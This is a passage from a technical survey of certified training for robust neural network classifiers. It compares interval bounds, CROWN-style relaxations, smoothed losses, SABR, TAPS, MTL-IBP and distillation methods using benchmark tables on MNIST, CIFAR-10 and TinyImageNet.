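Intervals did best on five of the six networks and were 0.7 points behind CROWN-IBP on the other. CROWN, the tightest of the five relaxations, trailed intervals by 5.5 to 20.5 points. The theorem applies directly to hBox, which is provably tighter than intervals on every network, but hBox did worse than intervals in every column. Jovanović and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with other initialisations, learning rates and optimisers and reached the same conclusions.

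All six networks were small and all the radii were large, conditions under which interval bounds do best. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' linear bounds had matched or beaten interval bounds, so tighter bounds do not always train worse.

### Jumps and curves in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to how the bounds change as the weights change. A single neuron is enough to show the effect. Let the margin be

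max(0, x + w) + 1,

where the input x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is the only trainable parameter. The pre-activation bounds are l = w − 1 and u = w + 1, so the neuron is unstable for any w between −1 and 1. The true smallest margin is 1 for all these values of w, because x = −1 switches the neuron off.

| w | True minimum | Intervals | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
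| −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CROWN's lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1 at w = 0, where u becomes larger than −l, and the bound drops from 1 to 0. At w = −0.1 the gradient is zero, so it gives the optimiser no information that a small increase in w would remove most of the bound. At w = 0.1 the gradient points towards larger w, although a small decrease in w would raise the bound to 1.

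DeepZ's bound is continuous here. Its slope is (w + 1)/2, which gives the bound (1 + w²)/2. The bound is lowest at w = 0, so training pushes w further from zero on whichever side it starts, until the neuron is always on or always off. Training on the true smallest margin would not push the neuron toward either state.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds from intervals and DeepZ are always continuous in the weights, but the bounds from the other three relaxations can jump. For hBox, the jump happens when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x + w) for x in [−1, 1]. Their difference is always 0, but while they are unstable, hBox treats their outputs as unrelated and bounds the difference below by −1 − w. This bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to 0 at w = 1.

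They call the other property sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and write each bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For intervals and hBox it is 1, so the bounds consist of straight pieces. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) is already a ratio, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. For M neurons per layer, the degree can reach

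2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹,

where B is two less than the number of linear layers. With five linear layers of 100 neurons, this is 5.4 billion. It is only an upper limit, and a high degree does little harm if the coefficients are small. But on a five-layer MNIST network, their plots do show jumps for CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox, most of them for CROWN, and strong curvature for DeepZ early in training.

### Adding jumps on purpose

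The five relaxations differ in tightness as well as in jumps, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of jumps. Jovanović and colleagues therefore loosened interval bounds in a controlled way. In one version they widened every interval before a ReLU by a constant ω on each side. In the other they widened it by between 0 and ω, following a sawtooth with a chosen number of jumps per unit change in the bound, so this version is never looser than the constant one. They trained the convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.3, with four runs per setting. Unmodified intervals had reached 86.8%.

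| Largest widening ω | Constant | 1 jump per unit | 100 jumps | 1,000 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

Going from 1 to 1,000 jumps hardly changes the average tightness, so the jumps cause the collapse in accuracy in the lower rows. An accuracy of 11.3% means that training failed completely. But with one jump per unit, the tighter, discontinuous version did better than the continuous one. Jumps can ruin training, but a modest gain in tightness outweighs the harm from a few of them.

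Removing the jumps from an existing relaxation was difficult. Fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 for every unstable neuron removes the jump at u = −l but creates a new one at u = 0, where the neuron switches off. Using the same lower line for neurons that are always off makes the bound continuous but much looser. Both versions trained worse than CROWN, and none of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried beat intervals.

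Lee and colleagues (2021) had already linked the paradox to the smoothness of the loss in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. Their theory assumes that the loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its rate of change has a fixed limit. Jovanović and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out jumps, so the theory does not cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

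### CROWN-IBP

Before these explanations appeared, Zhang and colleagues had found a practical compromise. Their training method computes two lower bounds on each margin, one from intervals alone and one from the CROWN-IBP relaxation. It then trains on the weighted average

(1 − β)·(interval bound) + β·(linear bound).

Any such average of two valid lower bounds is also valid. Training starts with β = 1, when interval bounds are loosest, and β falls to 0 as the radius rises. The comparison above kept β at 1 throughout, so it tested the CROWN-IBP relaxation without the shift to intervals.

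Zhang and colleagues wanted to end training with interval bounds because linear bounds seemed to over-regularise the network. They trained a four-layer MNIST network with Wong and colleagues' method while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. The second layer's weights did not grow in size, and at about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while certified error climbed. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and certified error rose much less.

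They also suggest why intervals are easy to train on. Interval propagation is a ReLU network of the same depth, with x − ε and x + ε as its inputs and the margin bounds as its outputs, so minimising the interval loss is ordinary training of this larger network. Linear bounds require a more complicated network with switches that depend on each neuron's stability.

The extra linear pass made each epoch about 2.5 times as long in Xu and colleagues' timings of the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. The next table compares the two methods on Gowal and colleagues' large architecture, using the same schedule for the weight on the ordinary loss.

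| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary error | IBP, certified error | CROWN-IBP, ordinary error | CROWN-IBP, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.14% | 2.81% | 1.17% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.74% | 8.73% | 2.17% | 7.03% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 28.91% | 46.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 55.27% | 67.76% |
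| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.88% | 78.91% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

CROWN-IBP lowered certified error in every row, by far the most at 2/255, the only setting in which Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 to the end of training and used the linear bound for certification. The better certification bound cannot explain the whole gain, because error under PGD also fell by about ten points. With another schedule, certified error was 46.03%, just below the 46.11% of Wong and colleagues' ResNet.

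At 8/255, the best CROWN-IBP run reached a verified error of 66.94%. Shi and colleagues later averaged 65.58% with interval bounds alone, after improving initialisation and batch normalisation. At large radii, the linear bound therefore probably helped mainly by stabilising the start of training, which other changes could do with less computation.

Interval training also produces networks that certify poorly under supposedly tighter bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with interval bounds and certified it at radius 0.3. Certified error was 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and colleagues' bound. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) trace CROWN's failure to lower lines that fall below zero, while interval lower bounds stop at zero. Setting the lower slope to 0 for every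 unstable neuron avoids this. They also prove that CROWN with suitably chosen lines is never looser than intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local minima are what spoils training, smoothing them out should let tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this prediction. They replace the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights,

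L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e),

where each entry of e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They prove that L_σ is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided that L does not grow too quickly with the weights. If the weights are also bounded, L_σ is Lipschitz continuous. Smoothing also makes local minima shallower.

The choice of σ matters. On a three-layer convolutional network, the DeepPoly loss (the same as CROWN's) had a bad local minimum near the current weights. The minimum remained at σ = 10⁻⁶ but was gone at 5×10⁻⁵. At 5×10⁻⁴ the loss was almost flat, so it gave little guidance for training.

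Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. The first, PGPE, draws random changes e, compares the losses at θ + e and θ − e, and moves the weights along each e in proportion to the difference. It needs no gradients of the loss, but they used 256 loss evaluations for each update. The second, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted points, which only doubles the computation needed for training.

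RGS handles jumps incorrectly. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, CROWN's smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5 at w = 0. RGS averages the ordinary gradient, which is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right, so it estimates the slope as +0.5 and moves w the wrong way. PGPE captures the drop because it compares the bound's values on both sides of the jump.

Balauca and colleagues trained a three-layer network with ordinary gradients and with PGPE. They certified every network with the same complete branch-and-bound verifier, so a looser training bound did not lower the score at test time. The table gives certified accuracy.

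| Dataset and radius | Intervals, gradients | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, gradients | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, DeepPoly beat intervals in every row, which supports the explanation based on the shape of the loss. But DeepPoly with PGPE beat the best gradient-trained network only at the two smaller radii. PGPE is a weak optimiser, since 256 evaluations explore only 128 directions in weight space, and interval training was three to four points worse with it than with gradients. Only the PGPE runs started from an adversarially trained network, so comparisons between PGPE and gradient training are less controlled than comparisons among PGPE runs.

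PGPE needs no gradients, so it can also train on bounds computed by an optimiser. On a very small MNIST network at radius 0.1, alpha-CROWN with a single optimisation step reached 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly with PGPE and 82.46% for interval bounds trained with gradients.

RGS made larger networks possible. The next table is for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
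|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer | 281,000 | intervals | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| Five-layer | 281,000 | DeepPoly | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| Five-layer | 281,000 | DeepPoly with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| Wider five-layer | 1.25 million | DeepPoly with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| Seven-layer | 17.2 million | intervals | 67.49% | 55.99% |

On the small five-layer network, DeepPoly beat intervals by almost eight points with ordinary gradients, so tighter bounds did not train worse at this radius and depth. Smoothing added less than two points. The smoothed five-layer network also came within about one point of an interval-trained network with 61 times as many parameters. The result was similar on TinyImageNet at 1/255, where a five-layer network with 1.17 million parameters reached 19.73% and an interval-trained network with 17.3 million reached 19.82%.

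Balauca and colleagues could not try DeepPoly on the seven-layer network because its bounds take too long to compute. Tight bounds can also require a lot of memory. Lyu and colleagues needed more than 12 GB to run CROWN on a single CIFAR-10 image with a four-layer convolutional network. At small radii, the time and memory needed to compute tight bounds therefore seem a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of training on them. At large radii, smoothing has not yet made tight bounds competitive with interval bounds.

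### What interval training does to a network

Networks trained on intervals use only part of their capacity. Lyu and colleagues observed that most neurons died during both IBP and CROWN-IBP training, meaning that they were off for every input in the ball around an image. A neuron that is off around one image may be on around another, so the share of dead neurons overstates the lost capacity. Lyu and colleagues tried to reduce this loss of capacity by replacing the ReLU with a ramp function with trainable parameters, which left neurons in more varied states. Their method achieved the best certified accuracy then known on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

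The remaining weights are restricted too. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, derive the restrictions for networks without ReLUs, where the exact output range is easy to compute. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact half-width of each output's range is ε times the matching row sum of |W₂W₁|, while intervals give ε times the row sum of |W₂||W₁|. The exact version multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The ratio of the exact half-width to the interval half-width is called the propagation tightness, and it equals 1 when intervals are exact.

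Without its ReLUs, the earlier example has hidden values x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and outputs their sum, 2x₁. The exact half-width of the output is 2ε. Interval bounds give 4ε, so the tightness is 1/2.

Interval bounds are exact only if no cancellation occurs, which means that for every input and output, the products of weights along all paths between them must have the same sign or be zero. If no weight is zero, three of the signs in any two-by-two block of the product W₂W₁ therefore determine the fourth. A network with d inputs and d outputs can then choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. No such network can output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because their coefficients have three plus signs and one minus sign. Zero weights can avoid this restriction, which may be one reason why interval-trained filters are mostly zeros.

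Mao and colleagues prove that an untrained network's tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. If the weights are independent and normally distributed and each layer has n neurons, each layer after the first multiplies the tightness by about 1.25/√n, by a calculation like the earlier one for interval growth. For n = 100 this factor is 0.125, so a network with five linear layers starts with a tightness of about 0.0002.

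Mao and colleagues measure tightness in ReLU networks locally, around individual inputs. Interval training raises it almost to 1, while training without intervals hardly changes it and gives higher ordinary accuracy but less robustness. They add that robustness does not generally require high tightness, so interval training sacrifices some accuracy only to make the network easier to verify, without making it more robust.

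This helps explain why adding layers helps so little. Every extra layer adds weights to each path's product, so more signs have to agree before intervals become exact. Greater width makes intervals looser at the start of training, but a trained network needs enough width because squeezing many values into fewer neurons makes interval bounds inherently imprecise. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, wider networks improved on the best certified accuracy of the time, while deeper ones did not. For linear bounds at large radii, Wong and colleagues had likewise gained only about one point from a ResNet that took 35 times as long to train.

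### What certifiable networks can represent

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that a ReLU network can be both accurate and easy to certify with interval bounds. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds, on every box in the region, within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. Jovanović and colleagues cite this theorem to show how far certified training remains from its theoretical limit.

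Later results appear to contradict it. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that, for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis cannot prove some valid robustness claim about those points. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al., 2024) showed that tighter relaxations can exactly analyse networks for more functions of one variable, but that some simple functions of several variables have no finite ReLU network on which even the triangle relaxation is exact for every box.

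The maximum of two inputs shows where the error comes from. A network can compute it with one ReLU as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between −ε and ε, the largest possible output is ε. Interval arithmetic adds the largest x₂ to the largest ReLU output, which gives a bound of ε + 2ε = 3ε. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, whose maximum is 2ε.

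The theorems are compatible because their conditions differ. Baader and colleagues' 2020 theorem shows that, for a given function and tolerance, a suitable network can be constructed, though it may be enormous. The impossibility results apply to a network fixed in advance or require zero error on every box. High certified accuracy does not require exact bounds, because a certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, and a small error is harmless wherever the true smallest margin exceeds it. But the approximation theorem does not guarantee that a network of practical size is enough or that gradient descent would find it.

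Constraining several neurons jointly can make a bound exact, as y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2ε did in the two-ReLU example, but no relaxation of this kind is exact for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026) prove this incompleteness in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, even for relaxations that use the tightest convex set over any finite number of neurons and layers.

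They also show two ways to restore completeness. One adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network, which does not work for single-neuron relaxations. The other divides the input region into convex pieces, and single-neuron relaxations need more pieces than multi-neuron ones. For the maximum of two inputs, splitting the square along the line x₁ = x₂ is enough, because the ReLU is always on in one half and always off in the other, so both halves give the exact bound ε. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest designing training methods around multi-neuron relaxations. PGPE could in principle train on such bounds without differentiating them, but Balauca and colleagues expect the computation required to restrict this to small networks.

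## Losses that combine attacks with interval bounds

During training, the loss only has to guide the weights towards a network that is robust and possible to verify. The best relaxation-based methods train on a value between the PGD loss, which can understate the worst case, and the interval loss, which can overstate it. This value is not guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss, but certification needs a valid bound only after training, when branch and bound is used to verify the finished network.

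### SABR, TAPS and weighted losses

SABR, from 2023, applies intervals to a smaller box. For each training image, it runs a PGD attack and draws a box of radius λε around the point the attack finds, with λ between 0 and 1. If this box sticks out of the ball of allowed inputs, SABR shifts it inwards until it fits. The loss is the usual interval loss, computed on the small box:

L_SABR = loss on the interval margins over the box of radius λε.

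SABR is adversarial training at λ = 0, where the box is a single point, and interval training at λ = 1, where the box is the whole ball.

In the network with two inputs and two ReLUs, the true smallest margin is 1 − 2ε and the interval bound is 1 − 4ε. The worst inputs all have x₁ = ε. If the attack finds any of them, SABR's value is 1 − 2ε − 2λε. For ε = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.12, compared with a true minimum of 0.2 and an interval bound of −0.6. If the attack finds none of them, the small box may not contain any either, and SABR's value can then exceed the true minimum.

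TAPS, also from 2023, divides the network instead of the ball. It uses intervals to bound the outputs of the first layers, then runs PGD inside the resulting box to search for the hidden values that give the worst output from the remaining layers. Mao and colleagues explain that the overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel. But the attack can't undo errors the intervals have already introduced. If TAPS splits the two-ReLU network after the ReLUs, the box still includes the point where both outputs equal 2ε, which no input in the ball can produce, and the attack will find it.

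TAPS is slow because it runs a separate attack for each class. It becomes interval training if every layer is on the interval side, and a form of adversarial training if every layer is on the attack side. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, simply averages the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP.

A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the margins first and then computes the loss:

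L_CC = loss on (1 − α)·(margins under attack) + α·(interval margins).

MTL-IBP and CC-IBP both reduce to adversarial training at α = 0 and to interval training at α = 1, but they can differ a lot in between. Suppose there is one rival class, the margin under attack is 2, and the interval margin is −20. The attack loss is then 0.13 and the interval loss is 20. At α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.33 and the CC-IBP loss is 0.16.

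De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, restates the general idea behind these losses, an idea he and several colleagues proposed in 2024. They call a loss expressive if increasing one parameter α moves it continuously, without decreasing, from the attack loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP all meet this definition, but TAPS can only move the split between attacks and interval bounds by whole layers.

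### Less regularisation and harder proofs

The two-ReLU network also shows how these losses reduce the pressure to switch neurons off. Lowering both hidden biases by t raises the interval bound by 2t, twice as much as the true smallest margin. CC-IBP's averaged margin rises by (1 + α)t, so a small α removes nearly all the excess pressure. SABR's margin rises by 2t only until t reaches 2λε, after which it equals the true smallest margin if the attack finds the worst input.

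How strongly training should emphasize interval bounds depends on the perturbation radius. Mao and colleagues tuned the methods on a seven-layer network with six ReLU layers and found the following best settings.

| Dataset and radius | SABR, box ratio λ | MTL-IBP, interval weight α | TAPS, ReLU layers left to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
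| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP gives the interval loss a weight of only 1%. SABR further reduces the influence of interval bounds in this setting by multiplying the box size by 0.8 after every ReLU. At 8/255, both methods rely much more on interval bounds.

The networks trained with little weight on the interval bounds are more accurate, but bounds that are fast to compute certify few of their predictions. The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each of three verifiers certified at 2/255. The "attack failed" column is the upper limit on the share any verifier could certify.

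| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack failed | Branch and bound | CROWN-IBP | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 54.57% | 54.22% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 50.14% | 28.22% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 44.79% | 12.12% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 30.92% | 0.72% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 23.31% | 0.62% |

Interval bounds certify almost nothing on the MTL-IBP network, although its loss includes an interval term. Branch and bound adds 41 percentage points to what CROWN-IBP certifies on this network, but only 1.4 points on the IBP network. It leaves 3.3% of images undecided on the MTL-IBP network, compared with 0.1% on the IBP network.

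Branch and bound remains feasible because the interval term still keeps most neurons stable. On the MTL-IBP network, interval bounds leave only 3.42% of neurons possibly unstable, and random sampling inside the balls found that 1.53% do switch. For the IBP network, the figures are 1.26% and 0.97%. The MTL-IBP network still needs more search, and checking it took about 75 hours on one GPU, twice as long as checking the IBP network. Training it took 10 hours, compared with about 3 for the IBP network.

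Setting λ or α too low also hurts certified accuracy. As either falls, ordinary and certified accuracy first rise together. Past some point, ordinary accuracy keeps rising but certified accuracy collapses, because the bounds become too loose for branch and bound to finish in time. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had a propagation tightness close to 0, meaning their intervals were far wider than the exact ranges. At large radii, tightness was much higher and had no clear relation to certified accuracy.

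### A uniform comparison

Researchers had usually compared a new method with results copied from earlier papers, which used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. CTBENCH reimplements six certified training methods in one library and tests them on the seven-layer network. It tries to certify each image with intervals first, then with CROWN-IBP if that fails, and finally with a branch-and-bound verifier limited to 1,000 seconds per image.

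Some earlier programs changed the batch normalisation statistics between the ordinary pass and the attack within a single update, so the two losses came from slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues corrected this in CTBENCH by setting the statistics once per batch. They also tuned an L1 penalty on the weights, because networks trained with the published settings often overfitted.

The table gives the retuned results, with the earlier published certified accuracy in brackets.

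| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: ordinary | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: ordinary | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% (52.85%) | 48.51% | 35.28% (34.97%) | 26.77% | 19.82% (17.87%) |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% (53.97%) | 48.25% | 32.59% (33.38%) | 28.44% | 22.14% (17.93%) |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% (62.84%) | 52.71% | 35.34% (35.13%) | 30.58% | 20.96% (20.46%) |
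| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% (61.56%) | 49.96% | 35.25% (35.10%) | 28.64% | 21.58% (20.82%) |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% (62.98%) | 51.49% | 35.11% (34.65%) | 30.63% | 22.31% (22.16%) |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% (63.24%) | 54.28% | 35.41% (35.44%) | 35.97% | 27.73% (26.09%) |

At 2/255, retuning raised IBP by 3.1 points and MTL-IBP by 1.2, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4. Poor tuning of IBP therefore doesn't explain most of the original lead. At 8/255, the lead shrank from 0.5 points to 0.1. Over three training runs at this radius, IBP averaged 34.99% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, with standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.2. MTL-IBP's clear improvement at 8/255 is in ordinary accuracy, which is nearly six points higher.

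The effects of tuning and implementation are hard to separate, because the corrected batch normalisation makes new settings possible. Mao and colleagues tried to separate them for IBP on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The old settings gave 93.18% in the new library, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

The six methods also fail on largely the same images, which suggests that some images are hard to certify whatever the loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 test images were certified on none of the six networks, compared with the 766 expected if failures were independent. At 2/255, the numbers were 2,350 and 35.

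### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 use knowledge distillation. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, because such networks are more accurate than certified ones, though hard to verify. The student has the same architecture and learns to imitate the teacher, while an interval term in the loss keeps it verifiable.

De Palma trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last linear layer. For each feature, his method, CC-Dist, starts at the student's value under attack and moves a fraction α of the way towards each end of the feature's interval bound. These two points form a shorter interval, and the penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the further end of it. For example, suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the interval bound is 0 to 5. With α =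 0.1, the shorter interval runs from 0.72 to 1.22 and the penalty is about 0.08. The full interval would give a penalty of 16. CC-Dist adds these penalties, multiplied by a small constant, to the CC-IBP loss with the same α.

The table gives averages over six training runs, certified with up to 600 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP, ordinary | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, ordinary | CC-Dist, certified |
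|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Certified accuracy improved by 0.6 to 1.2 points at the small radii. At 8/255 the gain was 0.16 points, well within the variation between runs. The students were easier to verify than their teachers. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, De Palma's verifier certified 64.4% for one student and 1.2% for its teacher.

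*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Its loss is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on the original image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α·L_IBP,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher affects only the attack term, so the interval term is the same as in MTL-IBP.

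In ordinary adversarial training, larger margins always lower the loss, whereas the teacher's probabilities give the student a finite margin to match. If the teacher gives the true class 90% and a rival 5%, the student's best margin over that rival is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother. Without any interval term, a CIFAR-10 student trained to imitate the teacher on unperturbed images alone withstood attacks at 2/255 on only 30.72% of images, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. Training with attacked images raised the student's figure to 73.62%.

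AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. When AD-CERT and CC-Dist shared a teacher, training program and verifier, CC-Dist's certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4.1 points lower on TinyImageNet, while its standard accuracy was about two points higher. But CC-Dist ran with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, below the 64.43% that De Palma reports. The gap between the methods therefore probably reflects the choice of teacher and settings as well as the loss.

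### Comparing trade-offs instead of single results

A single result per method can't show which method is better when one network has higher ordinary accuracy and the other has higher certified accuracy. For example, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original MTL-IBP network has higher ordinary accuracy than the one reported in CTBENCH (80.11% versus 78.82%) but lower certified accuracy (63.24% versus 64.41%).

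Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on its method's Pareto front if no other network from that method is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For each method and dataset, they ran an automatic search over 300 training configurations, varying even settings that earlier work had usually fixed. The search ranked networks by what fast, incomplete verifiers could certify. They then used branch and bound to check a selection of networks from the resulting front.

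These are some of the networks they found.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 55.11% | 33.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% |
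| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Some of the gains over CTBENCH are large, which suggests that some methods were undertuned there too. In CTBENCH, SABR reached 20.96% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, and CROWN-IBP reached 67.60% ordinary accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement for IBP and CROWN-IBP to the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the bound. Gowal and colleagues had used this shift in 2018, but later work dropped it.

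Kaulen and colleagues merged the fronts of all four methods. At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP remained on the merged front. SABR was better when ordinary accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP was better when certified accuracy did. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the front, and the differences between them were modest. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

The search trained each configuration only once, so a lucky run could put a network on the front. Retraining the selected configurations three times showed that some were worse than others on both measures. The standard deviation between runs reached 0.5 points, larger than many improvements reported in this field. The search may also have missed good MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, because fast verifiers poorly predict what branch and bound can certify on them. Across the ten such networks on the front,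 the rank correlation between the fast verifiers' results and those of branch and bound was only 0.33.

Like most of the field, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images. When they instead used a separate fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images to choose settings, every front at 2/255 became worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat higher than the same networks would achieve on new images.

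They also found that long time limits add little to comparisons. Checking the MTL-IBP front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds, but the front was the same. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of relying on longer searches.

### The best results so far

The table below lists the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in CTBENCH and the three studies from 2026. The last column shows the drop in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same architecture under standard training.

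| Dataset and radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 98.53% | 99.25% | 0.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 94.00% | 98.52% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.08% | 79.21% | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 35.84% | 53.69% | 37.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 30.67% | 39.75% | 8.2 |

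On MNIST, the leading methods are too close to rank. On Downscaled ImageNet at 1/255, the best certified accuracy is CC-Dist's 14.12%, more than twice the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues certified in 2018. CC-Dist's standard accuracy of 28.62% is about 12 percentage points below that of its adversarially trained teacher.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved much more at radius 2/255 than at 8/255. Since 2018, it has risen by 11 points at 2/255, from Wong and colleagues' 53.89%, but by less than four points at 8/255, from Gowal and colleagues' 32.04%.

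Better verification could add little to the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy at 8/255. The network misclassifies 46.3% of the unperturbed images, and attacks succeed on another 17.0%. Only 0.9% withstand the attacks but lack a certificate. At 2/255, the corresponding shares are 20.8%, 10.8% and 3.3%.

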